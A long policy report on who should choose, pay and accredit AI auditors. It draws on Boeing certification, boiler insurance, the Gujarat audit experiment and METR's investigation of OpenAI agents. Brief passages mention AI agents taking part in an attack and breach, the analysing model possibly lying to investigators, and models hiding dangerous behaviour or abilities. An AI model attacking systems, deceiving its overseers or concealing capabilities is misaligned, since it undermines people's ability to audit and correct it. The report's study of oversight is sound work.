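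### Aircraft: the manufacturer's own employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates inspection work to employees of the company being inspected. Under section 44702 of Title 49, it can authorise qualified private persons to test and inspect aircraft and issue certificates on its behalf. For decades it appointed individual engineers at manufacturers, who reported to FAA engineers on this work. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which a company runs a unit that can approve designs on the agency's behalf. Boeing's unit began work under this system in 2009.

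Boeing chose the unit's members, paid them and managed their careers. The FAA approved the unit's procedures, decided which parts of a project to delegate and audited the results. But fewer than 50 people worked in the FAA office that oversaw the unit, which had about 1,500 members.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing originally designed MCAS to make small adjustments at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail much further. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's certification engineers hadn't known about the change, although some of its flight-test staff had.

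A review team with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported on the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in October 2019. It found that the FAA had delegated a high proportion of the approvals to Boeing and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's work on MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, was adequate. The team also reported signs of undue pressure on members of the Boeing unit that handled the delegated approvals.

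The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report contains more evidence of this pressure. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit's members who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because regulators might demand more certification work and pilot training for a new one. A member of the unit agreed with the plan, even though he was supposed to represent the FAA.

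The FAA's independence was weak too. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, so giving more of the work to public staff might not have helped if the same managers had overruled them.

An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary considered delegation an effective and necessary part of certification, and in January 2020 recommended improving it rather than ending it. The FAA's acting administrator told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. The agency had an interest in defending its system, so the estimate may be high, but even half that number of employees would have been a large expansion. US airlines had no crash that killed more than one passenger between February 2009 and January 2025. Certification deserves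 some of the credit, along with better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each new member of a large manufacturer's certification unit and assign advisers members can talk to directly. Managers who interfere with members' work face civil penalties. The FAA can't delegate approval of critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The manufacturer must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Part of the act deals with new versions of old designs, which AI auditors will encounter far more often.

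The employees still depend on Boeing for their pay. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and layoffs.

The FAA has also taken back work it had delegated to Boeing. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It returned some of this work in September 2025, when Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Checking finished aircraft is much simpler than judging a new design, which probably made this work easier to take back.

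### Boilers: inspectors whose employer pays for the damage

Boiler explosions killed many Americans in the nineteenth century. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring boilers in 1866 and sent engineers to inspect them, mainly to avoid paying claims. States later passed boiler laws, and most accept inspections by insurers' employees.

The owner typically chooses an insurer and pays a premium that includes inspection. The inspector must pass an examination and hold a commission from the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, whose members are the chief boiler inspectors of states, Canadian provinces and some cities. The state usually requires its own credential as well. The inspector reports to the state, which decides whether the boiler can operate. State employees generally inspect uninsured boilers.

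Boiler explosions are now rare, though better steel, common design standards and automatic controls also helped. States get regular inspections of very many boilers without employing every inspector. An insurer could still be lenient to keep a customer, but it would have to pay for damage that a stricter inspection might have prevented. A dam consultant or classification society has much less to lose, apart from its reputation and the occasional lawsuit.

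Boilers are also easier to inspect than most things because they're numerous and fairly similar, and accidents happen often enough for insurers to learn which defects matter. An insurer can usually afford to pay for a ruptured boiler, but it might not be able to pay for the damage to a city downstream of a failed dam.

### Conditions that separate the better cases from the worse

Boiler owners also pay for their inspections, through their premiums, so whether the inspected company pays can't alone explain the difference. Experiments on auditors' pay show that who pays matters, but in these cases much also depended on what else the inspector had to gain or lose. The Boeing arrangement had the weakest incentives, because the inspectors' employer would benefit directly from a quick approval. Boiler insurers have the best incentives, but a government could copy them only where someone can bear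 the cost of an accident.

The regulator also has to know enough to disagree with the inspector. The Coast Guard and the FAA both delegated work partly because they were short of specialists, and then had too few to check it. Delegation can make this worse over time, because government staff get less practice when a private body does the work. Approving inspectors' credentials is no substitute for checking their work. At Oroville, FERC had approved qualified engineers but had no one to compare their conclusions with the original records.

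That comparison requires both the inspector and the regulator to have access to the underlying evidence. Eight successive reports at Oroville gave much less assurance than eight independent reports would have, because the later ones relied on the earlier ones. The FAA lacked an up-to-date account of what MCAS could do. AI auditors in Illinois could make the same kind of error if developers show them only documents.

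Finally, the government needs a realistic way to replace a bad inspector, and the company shouldn't be able to escape a strict one. Shipping's transfer rules prevent such escapes fairly well. Replacing a bad inspector is harder when one body does most of the work, as ABS does for large American ships. The FAA could take back the certification of finished aircraft because it had the staff to do it, but it has never had the staff to take back most of Boeing's design approvals.

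## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Comparing inspections of dams, ships and aircraft can't isolate the effect of who pays the inspector, because they differ in too many other ways. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors got their work and their pay, then had other people re-measure the pollution. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the legal limits. But the researchers changed four things at once, so the result can't be attributed to payment alone.

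### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing to enforce pollution standards. Each year, a heavily polluting plant had to hire and pay an auditor. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict because audit teams needed relevant degrees and new certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

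In practice, a plant could shop around for an auditor that would give it a good report. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and plants in the ordinary system paid about $480 on average. Properly collecting and testing samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about $800, so auditors were probably making up some of their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

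- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter received $700.

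The colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants in the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of these readings just below the limit (at 75–100% of it), compared with 19% in the colleges' measurements. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

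Under the new system, that figure fell to about 5%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. But auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants in the new system polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic pollution in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

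Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think the board's penalties explain this. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when they found a plant at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits of AI developers would probably also do less good if officials rarely acted on them.

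The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers had too few plants to test each one separately. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements, and a generous fee would achieve little if nobody checked the auditor's work, because the auditor could keep the money and still write a favourable report.

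The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. It ran for only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking if it had run longer.

### Audits of factories that supply global brands

Research on supply chains also links auditors' leniency to who pays them, although without random assignment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers against codes of conduct, which cover issues such as child labour and fire safety. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid rather than the buyer. They also recorded fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, or had less experience or training. Nobody rechecked the suppliers, so we can't tell from the study how many violations the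 auditors missed. Buyers usually decided who would pay, and the audits they paid for might have differed in other ways.

Auditors told Human Rights Watch about more direct pressure, such as requests to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones orally or in separate emails instead of putting them in the report.

Short and Toffel reviewed the wider research in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* and found that auditors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the company, could sell it other services, or face more competition. More AI auditors would relieve the current shortage, but if developers choose their own auditors, the added competition would also make it easier for them to find a lenient one.

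Contrary to the assumption that independent firms do better, Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020) found in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* that a global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. The brand's auditors were checking its suppliers, not the brand itself, so they had no need to please the factories they visited. The brand could also supervise them closely, whereas an outside firm on a fixed fee may do as little work as it can. In AI, the closest equivalent to the brand's auditors would be government inspectors, not a developer's own safety team.

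### METR's investigation of OpenAI

An AI developer can also support an evaluator without paying it a fee. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, confirm that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face incident. They did accept free credits for running OpenAI's models, which they used to analyze more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI's agents, many of them millions of tokens long. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of credits over six days, roughly what Brundage and colleagues expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost.

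Credits are less tempting than cash because METR couldn't keep them as profit. But METR depended on OpenAI for much more than credits. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also supplied the data. At METR's request, it raised the investigators' usage limit for its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute.

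METR had several safeguards. OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the report states at the start that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. The noted exceptions include details of how OpenAI trained and used one of the models.

The investigators also tested whether their data was complete. They picked 100 messages that the AI agents had sent one another and looked for each sender's transcript. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents that sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a sensible test for accidental gaps, but it would be weaker at detecting deliberate removal from both the messages and the transcripts, since OpenAI had supplied both.

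GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators checked some of its work by hand and caught errors. They didn't notice it lying, but they couldn't rule that out.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a pressure that none of these safeguards removed. METR relies on "maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and the investigators worried that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues make the more general point that an evaluator that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. A legal right of access would help more than a rule about payment, which can't fix this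 problem when the evaluator is unpaid.

### Four ways to choose and pay AI auditors

The Illinois act, California's SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance auditors all prohibit payment that depends on an audit's results. The table shows how that rule applies to four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | Conflict it removes | Conflict it leaves | What the rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|
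| Developer hires and pays | None | The auditor wants the developer to hire it again or buy other services | Stops extra pay for a favourable report, but not the hope of future work |
| Developer pays, government assigns | The auditor can't win audits by being lenient | The developer may haggle over fees, pay late, or offer consulting work | Stops the developer from adjusting the fee to suit the findings |
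| Fee-funded pool pays | The developer can't reward or punish the auditor through its audit fee | If the developer still chooses, lenient auditors still get more work | Little, if the pool pays a fixed rate |
| Government staff do the work | Inspectors don't need to win clients | Inspectors may want industry jobs, and their superiors may overrule them | Almost nothing, because staff receive salaries |

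A flat fee satisfies the rule even when the developer hires and pays the auditor, but a plant in Gujarat could have paid a flat fee in advance and still picked the auditor with the most lenient reputation. An AI auditor could face more pressure to please its clients because there are so few large developers. An auditor with five clients paying equal fees would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

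Duflo and colleagues suggest, however, that auditors in a market with only a few firms may have more reason to protect their reputations, even when the companies they audit hire them. METR would lose much of its value to everyone if people stopped believing its reports. But Duflo and colleagues also warn that recent American experience suggests reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

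Having the government assign auditors would remove their incentive to please a developer in order to be rehired, but random assignment every year wouldn't suit AI well. A new auditor would need a long time to learn a developer's systems, and only two or three organizations might be qualified and free of conflicts. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to do this kind of initial learning. An assignment of, say, three years would let the auditor use what it had learned without giving the developer any say over the next assignment. The government would also have to set a minimum fee or amount of work. Otherwise, a developer could bargain the price down until the auditor had time only to read a few documents.

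A pool works best when combined with assignment. If developers could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even though the pool paid its fees. The power grid's levy already works this way, because power companies can't choose their auditor. An AI pool could also buy computing time, so auditors wouldn't need free credits from the companies they were examining. Brundage and colleagues list regulator-run pools and industry levies among the alternatives to having the audited company pay, along with payment by insurers or business customers. They don't recommend any of them yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

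Whoever controls the pool gains influence over the auditors. An official who wanted to protect a developer could assign it a weak auditor or refuse to pay for expensive tests. Published rules for assignments and fees would make this harder.

Government staff depend least on the developer's money, but Gujarat turned to private auditors partly because it was disappointed with public inspection. Government staff can also depend on developers for access. CAISI's employees, for example, test models under agreements that the developers chose to sign. Without a legal right to examine models and records, public inspectors could face some of the same pressure as METR.

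The ban on result-dependent payment could hinder a useful reform if legislators worded it too broadly. Gujarat paid auditors a bonus for accurate readings, whether or not those readings favoured the plant. A law that copied this bonus should explicitly distinguish payment for accuracy from payment for favourable results.

It would also need a way to measure accuracy. For AI, a second team could repeat a sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of the model, or re-read a sample of the developer's decision records. The ad hoc assessments in the FRONTIER Act could serve this purpose. Re-checking would be much harder for adequacy assessments, because two honest experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they might both give the conventional answer and not mention their doubts.

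## Should AI audits be done by public staff or by accredited private bodies?

A public fund could pay auditors whom developers hadn't chosen, but the government would still have to decide whether to employ those auditors itself or license private organisations. Most proposals combine the two and differ mainly on who should judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

### Public staff for the most sensitive work

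*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine industries, including aviation, accounting, medical software and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. It splits each audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it. Governments tended to do more of this work themselves when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, a company's claims were expensive to check, and the information was sensitive. The paper combines these four factors into a measure called criticality. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government checks the auditors.

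From this pattern, the authors derive a three-step logic for assigning audits:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor appointed by one.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them most efficiently. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Stein and colleagues would have public staff take part directly in testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon if its filters failed. Testers would need access that customers don't get, there is no standard method, and the results could be dangerous. Private firms, under public oversight, would check whether a developer has an emergency plan and follows it. Private firms would also do most security audits and standard benchmark tests.

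By this reasoning, private experts could still do sensitive work if the government appointed them. The paper suggests teams of officials, appointed specialists and senior staff from the developer.

By one estimate, a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of public staff for AI audits. The estimate comes from scaling the number of government audit staff in other industries to the American generative AI industry, which had revenue of about $25 billion in 2024. Scaling from aviation gives 600 to 900 people, and scaling from medical devices gives 100 to 200. Nuclear cybersecurity gives 1,250 to 2,000, but that figure is based on only about 40 actual staff.

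The authors call these figures rough and acknowledge that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. If AI revenue tripled, this method would triple the estimate even if the number of developers and models stayed the same.

The nine industries also show what governments do, which may not be what works best. Stein and colleagues didn't measure whether the audits were effective. They assume that audits work better when the auditor suits the conditions, which is plausible but doesn't establish how much public involvement is enough. Aviation ranks high on their scale of public involvement, yet Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

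A more practical objection is that governments may not be able to do this work well. Fathom, the nonprofit behind California's IVO bill, argues that most regulators lack the technical capacity to deal with something as complex as AI. But governments could pay for more capacity. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts the budget of CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, at $15 million and recommends at least $100 million a year. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, including equipment and support, $15 million would pay for 50 people and $100 million for about 330. The larger budget would bring CAISI within the range that Stein and colleagues suggest, although running large models could use much of the money.

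Sexton also worries about political interference. In June 2026, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. It acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. Sexton writes that no systematic evaluation had shown Fable to be riskier than other models. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

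Private testing alone wouldn't prevent this. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce would still decide whether to suspend a model, as Sexton points out. An independent assessment could make an arbitrary decision easier to challenge, but so could a published assessment by career civil servants.

### Licensed verifiers that compete

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger private role. A government would set the outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators to work out the technical requirements. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. To keep its licence, each regulator would have to show that its approach achieved the government's outcomes. In theory, this would stop regulators from competing by lowering safety, and they would presumably compete on cost and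 convenience instead.

Fathom's IVOs apply a similar idea to verification. Fathom (2026) argues that legislators can't write perfect rules for a technology that is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. Competing verifiers could improve their methods as the science advanced, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work was unreliable. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that a market could attract people such as former AI company engineers and insurance experts.

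The claim about speed is partly right. An IVO could adopt a better test soon after researchers published it, while an agency that had written the old test into a regulation would have to amend it first. But an agency could also regulate outcomes and let its examiners choose the tests. Much of the flexibility comes from keeping technical methods out of the law, whoever does the testing. Private bodies can probably hire people and buy equipment faster.

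Competition could also reward speed and low prices over thoroughness. King expects developers to avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. Avoiding incompetent verifiers would be good, but a thorough one might also be slow and expensive. Plants in Gujarat could buy audits for less than a proper inspection would have cost.

The main reply is that a lenient verifier would risk its licence, but the government would have to notice the leniency first. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could go for years without an accident exposing its mistakes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that lawmakers could eventually set targets for private regulators, such as the number of incidents that injure people or damage property. Results against those targets might show poor control of common harms, but little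 about whether a verifier could prevent something that had never happened. The government would therefore have to repeat some of the verifiers' work, so it would need capable staff of its own even in a mostly private system.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money when judging how dangerous a developer is. This resembles boiler insurance, but an insurer's losses normally stop at the policy limit. If a policy covered $1 billion, the insurer would have little financial reason to distinguish between a $2 billion accident and a $200 billion one.

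If verification were voluntary, developers could escape a strict verifier even more easily, by leaving the system. Fathom originally described a voluntary system in which companies would seek certification as a "gold standard". It now supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require the biggest developers to retain an IVO. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

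### Starting with government examiners

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that would later let private bodies check compliance but would never let them judge whether a framework is adequate. ARI argues that judging adequacy also helps determine what the next set of federal standards should require, which it considers the government's job.

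At first, federal staff would do all the work. Some would test models, and a separate team would examine developers' safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks. Once a designated official certified that there were enough accredited private verifiers (IVOs) for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, each developer would also choose an IVO to examine its compliance in that area. In the final phase, two IVOs would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Federal staff would still conduct some examinations.

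The second examination is a sensible protection against lenient verifiers. If the two results differed markedly, there would be a review, and an IVO that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation. The IVO chosen by the developer would therefore have to consider what the other might find. A government-run fund would also collect fees from developers and pay the IVOs.

In some of the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, such as aviation and medical products, public bodies generally started by learning from continued access to companies' information. That helped them write more standard guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work. Stein and colleagues worry that if public bodies don't go first, private auditors may keep what they learn to themselves.

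However, it's unclear how private verifiers would develop during ARI's first phase, when the plan wouldn't require any developer to hire one. Audits under the Illinois act and voluntary work for developers might support a few. ARI would also consider giving IVOs some protection from lawsuits at first, then reducing it as the government came to rely on them.

ARI replies that its plan doesn't depend on a private market emerging. But it also writes that the government "probably cannot sustain the throughput" to examine every developer and risk continuously as the industry grows. If the private market failed, the government would have to examine companies less often or hire many more people.

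Third Way is less concerned with who does the testing. Sexton wants someone to decide whether each frontier model is safe before its release, and thinks either CAISI or IVOs could do this. CAISI could more easily use classified information and would have clearer authority, but government agencies can be slow. IVOs could work faster, but might become "rubber stamps" because developers pay them.

Sexton criticises the FRONTIER Act because it never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. An IVO that reported every six months might not assess a new model until customers were already using it. But requiring approval before release would make any shortage of auditors more harmful, because a backlog would delay products. Sexton would reduce the harm by letting trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first and by making decisions temporary and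 reversible where possible.

### How many auditors are there?

ARI states that no healthy IVO market exists, but it doesn't estimate how many competent auditors there are. METR's involvement at Anthropic, at OpenAI and in the Hugging Face investigation suggests that there are few trusted model evaluators. But the companies decide whom to let in, so this doesn't show how many people could do the work.

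Stein and colleagues think some model or security audits could need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat. ARI lists five areas of risk: weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, automated AI research, manipulation, and AI autonomy. At a dozen people per area, auditing one developer would take 60 people, and auditing five at once would take 300. The real number could be much lower if teams moved from one developer to the next, or higher if auditors worked continuously.

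The shortage is probably less serious for audits of governance and security, because compliance auditors and cybersecurity specialists already do similar work elsewhere. Fewer people have the combination of skills needed to test whether a model could help design a pathogen, or whether it is hiding its abilities.

A lack of money has also held back the private market. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* found limited demand for AI certification, little investment, and uncertainty about whether the standards would be ready. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that venture capitalists hesitate to fund a market whose ability to grow is unproven. Compulsory audits would bring in customers, but if they began too early, developers might have to hire whoever was available.

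Public examiners would also lack agreed standards, so they would have to make many of the same uncertain judgments, and working for the government wouldn't make those judgments more accurate. But a single public team could at least apply the same provisional criteria to every developer and revise them openly, while several private firms might each use their own.

### What accreditation would have to test

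Accreditation should cover particular kinds of work, because a group excellent at testing cyberattacks may know little about biology. ARI proposes accrediting IVOs separately for each area of risk. An accreditor would have to test at least the four qualities in this table, which combines published proposals with some practical checks.

| Quality | What the accreditor could check | What could justify withdrawal |
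|---|---|---|
| Competence | Staff expertise in the relevant risk; results on a trial audit | Loss of key staff; repeated failure to find serious problems |
| Independence | Owners, shareholdings, income, other services and former employers | An undisclosed conflict; too much income from one developer |
| Security | Staff clearances and protection for model weights and dangerous test results | A serious leak, or failure to fix known weaknesses |
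| Methods | Whether another team can repeat the work and whether the tests find known flaws | Outdated tests, invented results or conclusions the evidence doesn't support |

The accreditor could test applicants' methods by giving them a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour and seeing whether they find it. This would reveal more than a list of qualifications, which was not enough at Oroville. The accreditor would need to change the hidden behaviour regularly so that applicants couldn't prepare for it.

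Strict independence rules could make the shortage worse. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that private regulators will need some staff from the AI industry. It suggests requiring those staff to sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards, and limiting the share of staff with industry experience. ARI would restrict moves between developers and auditors, and would cap the share of an IVO's revenue from any one developer. With only five developers, a 20% cap would force an IVO with no other business to work for all five and charge them equal fees. ARI would therefore adjust the cap to the size of the market.

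An accreditor should be able to suspend an IVO quickly for a serious failure, such as leaking a model's weights, and then give it a chance to contest permanent withdrawal. For less urgent problems, it could withdraw accreditation for only one area of risk. In either case, someone else would have to review the IVO's recent work and take over its clients. The permanent federal examiners in ARI's plan could do this, which would make withdrawal a more credible threat. The US Coast Guard had no reserve staff to take over when ABS's surveys fell short.

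### Constitutional limits on private regulators

The US Constitution limits what Congress could let an IVO do. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help carry out federal regulation only if a federal agency has "authority and surveillance" over it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). In 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, it allowed boards of coal producers to propose minimum prices because a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

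The Court applied the same principle in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. A private nonprofit estimates the costs of a fund that supports telephone and internet services, but the Federal Communications Commission sets the rate that companies pay. The Court upheld the arrangement because the nonprofit's recommendations couldn't take effect without the commission's approval.

Recent litigation over horse racing tests how far this principle applies to enforcement. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees it. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the rules, so Congress let the FTC cancel, add to or change them. The Fifth, Sixth and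 Eighth Circuits have all accepted that change, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

The courts still disagree about enforcement. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* struck down the racing authority's enforcement powers because it could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and seek injunctions "all without the FTC's say-so". The FTC could review a penalty, but usually only after it had taken effect. The court distinguished the authority from FINRA, a private body that regulates stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors, but the FTC has no equivalent powers over the authority.

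The Sixth Circuit upheld the same enforcement provisions in December 2025. It gave weight to the FTC's power to review penalties and to write rules, which could even require the authority to ask permission before bringing a case. The plaintiffs also had to show that the law could never operate validly, because they had challenged it as a whole.

In May 2026, the states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to the docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The federal government sought review of the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Both petitions were still pending on September 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold in the meantime.

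An IVO that inspects a developer and sends its findings to the Commerce Department looks fairly safe under either court's reasoning. The department would decide whether to act, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. The legal risk would be greater if an IVO could fine a developer, or if a developer needed an IVO's approval to release a model. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets, lists fines, compulsory audits and removing licences among the usual powers of existing private regulators. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring federal approval before an IVO's decision took effect and by letting the department reverse the decision or take over the case.

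That approval might still add little to safety. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court considered an agency's approval sufficient "regardless of how freely given". A department without the staff to question an IVO's findings could therefore approve them all and still satisfy the Constitution.

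## How would a fee on AI developers be calculated?

A pro rata fee depends on which costs the government recovers and how it divides them among the companies. New York's law leaves the method of division to the regulator.

### The sum to be raised

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The $15 million that Sexton and others cite includes money from a $10 million federal technology fund loan, which the think tank IFP says was spread over 2025 and 2026. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader in November and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

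*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027, though IFP puts the request at $27 million. Congress hadn't decided by mid-November. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $1.1 billion for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but no separate figure for CAISI.

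Other proposals in Congress range from $20 million to $100 million a year. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill from Representative Obernolte that would authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. A broader bill he co-wrote would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and he hoped the House would pass it before the new Congress begins on January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). An authorisation only sets a target, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

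IFP's estimate is more useful because it is based on the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI. IFP estimated the staff each task would need and assumed that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year (a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover overheads). It then added support staff, contractors and computing. A limited version of CAISI would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up.

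Britain already spends close to the middle of this range. Its technology department, DSIT, planned £60 million a year for the AI Security Institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is about $80 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, without specifying the period. Spread over four years, the new money would raise the annual budget by half.

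These are budgets for testing centres, and a single audit costs much less. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to several million dollars a year. If a deep audit cost $5 million a year, auditing four developers would cost $20 million. A $100 million programme would therefore have to do much more than audit them, such as invent new tests, check private auditors' work and investigate incidents.

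A legislature would have to decide how much of that extra work developers should pay for. IFP's $84 million includes money for shaping international standards and monitoring foreign AI, which American developers could fairly say isn't part of their own regulation. Taxpayers could fund that work, as they do the NRC's excluded activities. Setup costs also need separate treatment. If four developers had to split $200 million of these costs equally in the first year, each would owe $50 million on top of its normal fee. If the payments were spread over ten years, each would owe $5 million a year, before interest.

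### Five bases for the fee

The table gives a formula for each basis. "Total" means the whole cost to be recovered that year.

| Basis | One developer's fee | What it rewards | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Total ÷ number of developers | Growth, since a bigger company pays no more | Merge with another developer, or stay just below the legal threshold |
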